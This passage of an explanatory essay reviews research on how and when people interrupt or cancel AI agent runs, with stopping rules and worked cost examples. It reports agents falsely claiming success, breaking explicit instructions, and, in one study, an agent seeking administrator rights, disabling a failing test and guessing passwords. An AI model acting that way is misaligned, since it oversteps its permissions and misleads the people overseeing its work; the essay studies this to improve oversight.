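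Users also couldn't have raised many of the later objections sooner. A user may not be able to tell that a button looks wrong until the agent has built the page. Users pushed back in 74% of turns about the visible parts of websites and apps, one of the two highest rates among 20 topics. Baumann and colleagues also count changes of mind as pushback, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", and these don't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake.

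The pushback figure is also less reliable than the interruption figure. The session logs mark interruptions explicitly, but a language model classified the other messages as pushback or not. In a check against 100 human-labelled messages, its classifications were correct 79% of the time.

One example in the collection shows a progress display working as intended. A user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word, so this was a correction rather than a cancellation.

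Interruptions are also unusually common just after the agent has finished a plan. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. This is a good time to object, because the user has a plan to read and the agent hasn't changed any code yet. The finding gives some support for the research plans that ChatGPT and Gemini show before a run. It is weaker evidence for live traces, because users may be responding to the plan rather than to something they noticed while the agent was working.

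SWE-chat's closest evidence about cancellation comes from the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. Baumann and colleagues read them and found that interruptions often ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful, but they don't give a number. The ratings came from a language model that was instructed to weigh heavily how a session ended and to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign. A session would therefore tend to get a low rating even if the user stopped it after one minute because the run was hopeless.

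An even bigger problem is that the collection may be missing many cancelled runs. Developers contribute sessions through a tool called Entire, which stores the logs alongside the code changes they save. If a user discards everything the agent did, the log never reaches the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and were scored zero. Nobody knows the true share, but the missing sessions are probably the ones in which users were most likely to cancel.

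The 589 developers in SWE-chat aren't typical either. They work on public projects and chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Developers who know that anyone can read their sessions may supervise the agent a little more carefully, though this is a guess.

### Does the agent stop to ask first?

An agent that asks a clarifying question, such as "Which Congo do you mean?", can keep a run from going wrong even when no one is watching the display. It is unclear how often coding agents ask such questions, even for a single product.

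Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the gap grew as tasks became more complex. According to the software company Cosmic's blog post about the study, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. The agent asked in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. Anthropic found the reverse, and Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising.

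Part of the difference is that the 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks. In SWE-chat, too, agents asked more often when the user wanted them to write code (6.8% of turns) than to explain or test it (2.7%). The studies may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues seem to count only questions Claude asked through a special tool, while Anthropic may also have counted messages that simply ended with a question like "Should I go ahead?"

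Many of the agent's own stops also happen for reasons other than misunderstandings. In Anthropic's data, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%), while 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

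Questions from the agent make interruption rates harder to interpret. If the agent asks about a missing detail before it starts, the user has one less reason to interrupt later. A low rate could therefore mean that the agent is good at asking questions, even if nobody is watching the display.

### Which mistakes people notice

The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in because the agent was doing the wrong thing, not because it was about to do something dangerous. They could choose several reasons:

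- The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It changed more than they had requested (51%).
- It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they count the developers who gave each reason, while Anthropic's count interruptions. A developer who has stopped one risky command counts as much as one who corrects misunderstandings every day. Still, both studies suggest that misunderstandings are a very common reason to step in.

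It can be hard to tell from a progress display that an agent has misunderstood the task, because every step may look sensible. The user has to compare the work with what they had in mind. Excessive changes can be easier to spot, since the extra files may appear in a list of edits.

The survey also found that 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Restarting is similar to cancelling because the developer gives up on the existing conversation. But developers may restart between turns, when no agent is running, so the figure isn't a cancellation rate.

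Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied how such problems surface in 20,574 real sessions. More than a quarter of the sessions come from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 cases of *misalignment*, meaning that the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. A check of 200 cases suggested that about 93% were genuine.

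The most common problem, in 38% of cases, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, for example by building a page that scrolls forever when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 23% it gave a false account of its own work, such as saying an upload had succeeded when it had failed. A case could fall into more than one category.

A user watching the trace might catch an agent breaking an instruction about something visible, such as which command to use. A false report of success is much harder to catch during the run because it typically comes at the end. Tang and colleagues found that broken instructions and false reports both made up a growing share of misalignment cases between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate per turn fell.

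Tang and colleagues counted a case only if the developer objected in the conversation. Their data leave out errors that nobody noticed or that the developer fixed by hand without mentioning them, so the study can't show how many mistakes users miss.

The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33% of cases. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came from the developer taking over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. When an agent fixes a mistake before anyone complains, there is usually no objection to count as a case, so the 2.99% is weak evidence of how often a user who waits will see the agent recover.

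Tang and colleagues don't report how many objections came mid-turn either, but their findings suggest that more is at stake when users delegate larger pieces of work. They compared agents inside a code editor with agents run from the command line, which developers tend to use for broader tasks. When an agent damaged something, the damage reached beyond the immediate code or task to the wider project in 31% of command-line cases and 13% of editor cases. It reached external systems in 8% of command-line cases and 2% of editor cases. The researchers doubt that developers can continuously review agents' work as agents run for longer in the background.

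### From short turns to twenty-minute runs

An interruption rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to turns that typically last 45 seconds. A twenty-minute run lasts as long as about 27 of them. Suppose that users have a 5% chance of interrupting in every 45 seconds, and that their attention and the number of visible problems stay constant throughout. The chance of at least one interruption in twenty minutes would then be:

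1 − 0.95^(1200 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.75

Users would interrupt about 75% of twenty-minute runs. If a study of real runs found a much lower rate, such as 10%, users might have stopped paying attention, or long runs might have had fewer visible faults per minute.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. With SWE-chat's figures of a 4.5% interruption rate per turn and a median turn of 20 seconds, the share of twenty-minute runs that users interrupt rises to 94%. But both calculations use the median turn length, while the number of interruptions per minute depends on the average, which is longer because of a few very long turns. If turns averaged three minutes (an invented figure), a 5% rate per turn would mean that users interrupted only 29% of twenty-minute runs.

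The calculation's assumption that users pay constant attention is also doubtful. Users tend to stop watching during long waits, and many interruptions cluster at particular moments, such as the end of planning. Even if the calculation were accurate, most of the interruptions it predicts would probably be corrections rather than cancellations.

Anthropic's data offer weak evidence that people supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures rely on Claude's judgements, and Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks also aren't always long, and involvement could mean approving an action rather than watching a display.

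A lower interruption rate on long runs could also reflect better preparation. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers begin overseeing an agent before it starts work, by setting limits, revising its plan with it and suggesting solutions that steer it away from likely mistakes. People may do this more carefully when they are about to leave the agent alone for an hour, which would give them fewer reasons to interrupt it.

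Researchers could get a better answer by counting interruptions separately for turns of different lengths. SWE-chat already includes long turns, with one in a thousand lasting at least 55 minutes. Abandoned sessions would still be missing, but an interruption rate for turns longer than ten minutes would be much more useful here than an average dominated by 20-second turns.

### Other kinds of agents

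No cancellation rates seem to be available for deep-research tools, cloud coding agents or general-purpose agents, though the companies could presumably calculate them. Counting how often people press the stop buttons that Mistral and GitHub provide, and how many minutes into the run, would provide much of the missing data.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for agents that use a web browser. The researchers recruited 20 people to do 20 tasks each with a browser agent that participants could pause or override at any time. Half of the tasks were standard ones, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other half. The researchers recorded every action and whether the person or the agent took it.

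People differed greatly in how they stepped in. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

- Hands-off users let the agent work alone and never intervened.
- Takeover users intervened rarely and usually late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users made brief, fairly early corrections and handed control back.

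Takeover users come closest to cancelling, since they often don't let the agent continue. But the task itself goes on, and the agent may have done most of the work by then. The researchers don't report how many tasks ended this way.

These differences are another reason to doubt the 75% figure. An average of 5% could come from some people who interrupt constantly and others who never do. If half of all users never interrupted, users could interrupt at most about half of long runs, however long those runs lasted.

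Participants' reasons for stepping in often depended on seeing the agent at work. Some saw it click on the wrong thing or keep repeating an action that had failed. Others hadn't thought to specify a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent heading for something they didn't want. Some worried about a mistake they couldn't undo and stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially on tasks where it had failed them before.

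But these tasks were short, averaging just under two minutes for the standard ones and about a minute and a half for the others. Participants had also agreed to work with the agent for a study, so they had less reason to turn to something else than someone who has requested a report and been told to expect a notification.

Tests with simulated users can't show when a real person would interrupt an agent. In the experiments described in *When Users Change Their Mind*, the researchers chose when to interrupt web agents, doing so 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through a task. The results help show how well an agent copes with an early or late correction.

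Also, no published experiment seems to have given people different progress displays for the same failing run and measured how quickly they cancelled it. Some studies come close but measure other things. Pu and colleagues recorded where people spent their waiting time, and Chang and colleagues counted the errors left in a spreadsheet. Guo and colleagues built a version of their browser agent that asks for help when it predicts that the user is likely to step in. The 16 people who tried it rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original, but the ratings don't show whether they stopped bad runs sooner.

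This research is moving quickly, so more relevant work may already exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues of ways for people to oversee computer-using agents. To measure the effect of the display, researchers could plant the same mistake at the same minute of a long run, randomly assign people to see a full trace, a short status line or a blank screen, and record when each person stops the agent. They would also need to include runs with no mistake, because otherwise a display that makes people cancel every run would appear to help them catch mistakes.

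## When stopping a run early is the right decision

A user should stop a run when finishing it is worth less than the best alternative. This depends on the agent's chance of success, which progress displays don't show, so the user has to guess it from signs like error messages or a page that hasn't moved. One good reason to stop is that the agent keeps running into a barrier only the user can remove. A single error or a slow page usually isn't reason enough.

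### The stopping rule

The user should stop the run if

pV − c < R

where:

- p is the chance that the run will end in a usable result
- V is what a usable result is worth to the user
- c is what the rest of the run will cost in time and money
- R is the value, after costs, of the best thing the user could do instead, such as starting again, doing the task by hand or dropping it

Suppose a correct report on the Republic of the Congo is worth $20 to the user, and a full twenty-minute run costs $2, counting the fee and the wait. A new run with a clearer request would have a 90% chance of success, so R is 0.9 × 20 − 2 = $16. After one minute, the user sees three searches about Kinshasa and estimates a 10% chance that the agent will notice its mistake. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1.90 = $0.10, which is less than R, so the user should stop the run.

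Now suppose the agent is researching the right country, but the page has not updated for a minute at the halfway point. If the user still thinks the run has a 90% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17, which is more than $16, so the user should wait. The rule slightly undervalues waiting, because a user who waits can still start again if the report turns out badly.

Correcting the agent mid-run can be better than cancelling or letting it continue. If the product allows it, typing "Brazzaville, not Kinshasa" should raise p to about 90% without ending the run. Cancelling makes more sense when the work so far is useless or a correction would be harder to explain than a new request.

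R also depends on the product. It is higher if the user gets partial results after stopping, and lower if a new run uses another task from the monthly allowance.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same rule for software that restarts agents automatically. The software should restart a run when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than carrying on. This rule also leaves out the effort already spent.

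### Sunk costs and impatience

Time and money already spent don't appear in the rule because stopping can't bring them back. A user who notices after fifteen minutes that the report covers the wrong country may feel it is too late to stop. This is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, and it would mean waiting another five minutes for a useless report.

Earlier work matters only through the state it has left the task in. A run that is going well and has one minute left is worth finishing because c is now tiny, not because the user has already waited nineteen minutes.

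Impatience has the opposite effect. The annoyance of waiting is immediate and the report comes later, so a user may overestimate c, or take slowness as a sign of failure and underestimate p. Sunk-cost thinking therefore keeps bad runs going, mostly late on, while impatience ends good runs, often early. If users stop too few bad runs and too many good ones, the overall cancellation rate might still look reasonable. No study seems to have measured sunk-cost thinking or impatience in people waiting for an agent.

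### A worked example

Suppose a user starts 100 runs of thirty minutes each. Twenty go wrong, and the problem is visible by minute six. The user checks then, stops 12 of the 20 bad runs and mistakenly stops 4 of the 80 good ones.

Of the 16 stops, 12 (75%) are right and save 24 minutes each, or 288 agent-minutes in total. The other 4 are mistaken and waste 6 minutes each, or 24 agent-minutes, because the user has to start those runs again.

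Watching every run for its first six minutes takes 600 minutes of the user's time, more than twice the net 264 agent-minutes it saves. Looking at each run for one minute at minute six takes only 100. A minute of the agent's time is usually worth much less than a minute of the user's, so even the short look is worthwhile mainly when a bad report would delay or mislead the user.

Now suppose the agent improves and only 5 of the 100 runs go wrong, while the user's skill stays the same. The user catches 60% of the bad runs, which is 3, and mistakenly stops 5% of the 95 good ones, which is 4.75 on average. Only about 39% of the stops are right. As agents improve, then, a larger share of cancellations will be mistakes unless displays improve too. To get back to 75%, the user could mistakenly stop only about one of the 95 good runs.

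The example also assumes that mistakes become visible earlier than they usually do. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the run was typically beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign came at about step 16. In a thirty-minute run, step 16 would be roughly minute 18. The table shows how the example changes if the user can't spot a bad run until then.

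| Bad runs per 100 | Visible at | Share of stops that are right | Agent-minutes saved | Agent-minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Minute 6 | 75% | 288 | 24 |
| 5 | Minute 6 | 39% | 72 | 28.5 |
| 20 | Minute 18 | 75% | 144 | 72 |
| 5 | Minute 18 | 39% | 36 | 85.5 |

At minute six, correctly stopping a run saves four times as much agent time as mistakenly stopping one wastes. A user who stops runs at that point therefore saves time overall if more than a fifth of the stops are right, even if most are mistaken. At minute 18, more than 60% of the stops have to be right. If the agent is reliable and its mistakes show late, this user would do better never to stop a run.

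The same problem arises when software decides whether to stop a run. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a coding agent's latest steps and stop runs that were likely to fail. They show that stopping runs lowers the cost per solved task only if the percentage saved on running costs, after subtracting the cost of monitoring, is greater than the percentage of would-be successful runs stopped by mistake.

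A monitor can be good at spotting failing runs and still cost more than it saves. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor at telling failing runs from successful ones, and its stops avoided 16.0% of the running costs. But having it read the traces added 44.9%, so each solved task became about a third more expensive. The 600 human minutes in the worked example are also a monitoring expense.

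Liang and colleagues also found that a threshold suited to one set of tasks can work badly for another. The same setting stopped 1.0% of good runs on one benchmark and 27.8% on another. One likely reason is that runs on the second benchmark were longer, so the monitor checked them more often and had more chances to raise a false alarm. People may well have a similar problem, since they have another chance to lose patience each time they check on a run.

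### Checks at scheduled moments

If most of the benefit comes from one well-timed look, software could choose when the user looks. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for this after watching eight people check agents' finished work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look.

Participants mostly went through the same cycle:

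1. *Confirmation:* they compared the result with what they had asked for.
2. *Diagnosis:* if it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and read forward to the first bad step.
3. *Correction:* they told the agent what to do instead.
4. *Redoing:* they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step.

An early check makes diagnosis and redoing shorter, but every check takes time. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time to a correct result for each possible position of the next check. In simplified form:

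T = confirm + P(no error) × rest + P(error) × (diagnose + correct + redo + rest after the repair)

Each word stands for the time that part takes. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the set of checks with the lowest total time. It places more checks where the agent is more likely to make mistakes or redoing work is slow, and fewer where checking is slow.

Forty-eight people tested the method with a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, taking 8 to 16 steps per task. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks the program chose and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. When participants found the first bad step, they marked it, and the agent redid everything from there.

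The extra checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%). Almost all of the benefit came from early mistakes, where participants finished about 29% faster. They finished about 2% faster when the mistake came in the middle and 4.5% slower when it came late. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred having the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the task.

This is good evidence that catching a mistake early is more valuable than catching it late. But the experiment tested scheduled checks, not voluntary watching. The software paused and prompted participants, so they didn't have to decide to look or notice a problem on their own. They also repaired runs instead of cancelling them.

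The results probably also overstate the benefit for a reliable agent. Every run in the time comparison contained a mistake, and when nothing is wrong the extra checks only add time. To plan the checks, the researchers assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5 to 93% of the time, so only about a third of tasks would come out entirely right. They also assumed that an agent never recovers from a mistake without help, but real agents often do.

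### An agent that is stuck

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an agent has enough evidence that it can't finish a task. They took 102 solvable programming tasks and planted one of 12 obstacles, such as a folder in which the agent could not save changes. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what counted as sufficient evidence, and a single error message was not enough. If software was missing, for example, the agent also had to try to install it and fail.

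Only outside help could remove six of the obstacles. The agents collected enough evidence of these obstacles in 98.6% of runs, at step 7.5 on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used all 80 steps.

In one of these runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash was supposed to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By step 5 it had failed to edit the file, seen that the administrator owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. It kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its steps ran out.

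A user who sees the same refusal after several different attempts has good reason to step in. The chance of success is close to zero until someone removes the barrier, and the rest of the run costs money and can do damage. In 3.89% of runs with a persistent barrier, the agent attempted something unsafe, such as guessing passwords, after it had sufficient evidence of the barrier. That risk is part of c.

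The user can often grant the permission and let the agent continue, which may be better than cancelling. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely asked for help. Whenever it did, a script removed the barrier so it could continue. When the researchers added a partly completed help request and reminders to review what work was still possible, the model asked more often and its success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

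Agents can also be given a better option, such as handing the problem to a person. When the researchers added a tool for this, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The results varied a lot by model. The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps even without the tool, so such runs may become rarer as models improve.

Two of the 12 obstacles were temporary faults that cleared if the agent retried. In ten runs with the new tool, the agent gave up on one of these faults too soon and failed a task it could still have completed. A user who cancels at the first error message risks the same mistake.

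The researchers used automatic rules to identify sufficient evidence, and nobody watched these runs live. The study therefore shows that the evidence was available early, but not that an ordinary user would have recognised it.

### An agent that has finished but keeps working

A run can also be worth stopping because it has gone well. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs in which eight open models fixed software bugs. To work out what would have happened if a run had stopped earlier, they replayed its recorded commands and scored the code at intermediate points with tests the agent never saw.

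In one study, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs with one agent program and 66% with another. With the first program, the agent submitted exactly the code it had when the tests first passed in 80 to 87% of cases. *Termination Lag* (2026) also reports that coding agents solve problems early in a run and then keep working.

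The table shows what three simple stopping rules would have done for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with letting it finish.

| Stopping rule | Cost saved | Change in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's tests first pass | 24–31% | Up to 3.9 points lower |
| Stop when the same code has passed twice | 23% | 1.0 point lower |
| Stop after a fixed number of steps | 13–21% | 8–16 points lower |

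The second rule looks best, although the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. Its effect also depends on the agent program. With the program that tends to revise its code more after a pass, the same rule saved 54% but lost 2.8 points. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early slightly improved results because the model's later changes broke more than they fixed.

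The fixed limit did worst because it ignored whether the code worked. Users who cancel after a set time, such as fifteen minutes, regardless of what the display shows, risk the same mistake. When the agent submitted its current code at the limit instead of nothing, the loss shrank to at most 4.3 points. Much of the loss therefore came from discarding the work, which gives products another reason to tell users whether a cancelled run keeps its partial results.

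A passing test is only moderately good evidence that the code is correct, since the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Asking the agent whether to stop doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked the main model at the first pass whether to submit, it chose to submit in only 6 to 7% of cases. When it chose to continue, its code was already correct 61 to 72% of the time.

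These were open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models may stop at better moments. Research reports also have no equivalent of a passing test. The closest is probably a complete draft that already answers the user's question but that the agent is still polishing. Stopping then makes sense if the user can keep the draft.

Yang and colleagues also calculated that perfect hindsight could save at most 75% of all costs for the main model. About half of that saving would come from stopping as soon as the code was correct, and half from abandoning runs that never succeeded. The second half is much harder to achieve, because there is no simple event, like a passing test, that identifies a hopeless run.

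### Whether starting again would help

Even when a run is clearly failing, R may be low. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a coding agent can fail because the task is too hard, the model is weak, or this particular attempt went badly. Running the same model again makes sense only in the last case.

In their illustration, an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are hard. Nine in ten failures are therefore on hard tasks, where a second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, so a user who restarts every failing run will usually get another failure.

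Real agents are less predictable than that. In a set of repeated runs by two older models, Shi and Assunção found that differences in task difficulty explained 53% of the variation in results, and chance differences between attempts explained 42%. Bad luck is therefore common, and a second attempt often has a real chance of succeeding, but it is hard to tell when. Shi and Assunção also tested software that predicts failure from a partial trace. Its predictions mostly reflected the task's difficulty and the model's ability, and the trace added practically nothing beyond those.

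This may explain why automatic restarts reduce token use without solving many more tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) presents a system that stops runs it predicts will fail and tries again. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), the system used 14.6 to 20.4% fewer tokens while stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Shi and Assunção report that restarting from scratch after its alarms raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

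A person can have an advantage here because they know what they meant. In the Congo case, the run is failing because the request was ambiguous. The user can fix that by adding one word, so R is high. If the agent has the right country but can't find any figures, a second run probably won't find them either, and the user may do better to phone the regulator or settle for a partial answer.

### Agents that look lost and recover

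Mistakes are normal in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. A user who cancelled at the first error would have ended most of these runs.

Error messages alone are a poor guide to whether a run will fail, since they appeared in about the same share of successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). The agent's response to them was much more informative. In successful runs with error messages, the agent responded to at least one 92% of the time. In failed runs, it did so before the point of no return only 37% of the time. Users therefore probably have more reason to stop an agent that ignores an error than one that reads it and changes course.

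Time spent on repairs is another clue. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Some successful recoveries take much longer, but a user could reasonably start to worry once an agent has spent ten steps on the same problem.

Some failures give no sign for a long time. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23. Like the Congo report, this run looked healthy to anyone who didn't check where the work was going.

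Zhao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell from a partial trace that a run could no longer succeed. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but found only 18.2% of these runs when it knew just the name of the task. When given the task's main requirements, it found 28.8%. Detection improved most for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%. Users who keep their original request in view while reading the trace should benefit in the same way. The agents in this study used models from 2025 and failed about two thirds of the time, so current ones probably recover more often.

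A step that looks like a mistake may also not hurt the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent many times from different steps of each to measure how its chance of success changed. They then asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

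A software engineer who did the same job marked a mistake in only 1 of the 10 successful runs. But when the researchers tested 10 steps the engineer had marked, the chance of success had not dropped at 5 of them. One person and so few steps are weak evidence about users in general, but the results suggest that people can be good at recognising a successful run and still misjudge which error will make a run fail.

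Whether a restart helps depends on its timing. Restarting each run at the point where the measurements favoured a fresh start would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but restarting where a judge had marked the first mistake would slightly lower it. Users can't make these measurements, which took an average of 331 extra attempts per run.

Slow output is an even weaker reason to stop, since long tool calls are normal and a page can freeze while the agent keeps working. Refreshing the page takes almost no effort and can change the user's estimate of p considerably, so it makes sense to refresh before cancelling.

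It is hard to tell how often real users stop good runs. Baumann and colleagues found that many of SWE-chat's lowest-rated sessions ended because the user interrupted before anything useful appeared. But the record of each of these sessions ends at the interruption, so it can't show what the agent would have produced.

The other common problem in these sessions was that the agent's work had nothing to do with the request, and a user who notices this early is right to stop the run. A good decision to stop can therefore look almost the same in the records as a hasty one.

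Researchers could separate correct stops from premature ones by resuming stopped sessions from the moment of interruption, several times each, and counting how many succeed. Shen and colleagues did this for failed runs on a benchmark. They could rebuild the agent's working environment exactly in 74% of cases, and they had tests for success. Real sessions would be harder to resume and judge, because they often depend on files that have since changed or been deleted, and sometimes only the user knows what a good result would have been.
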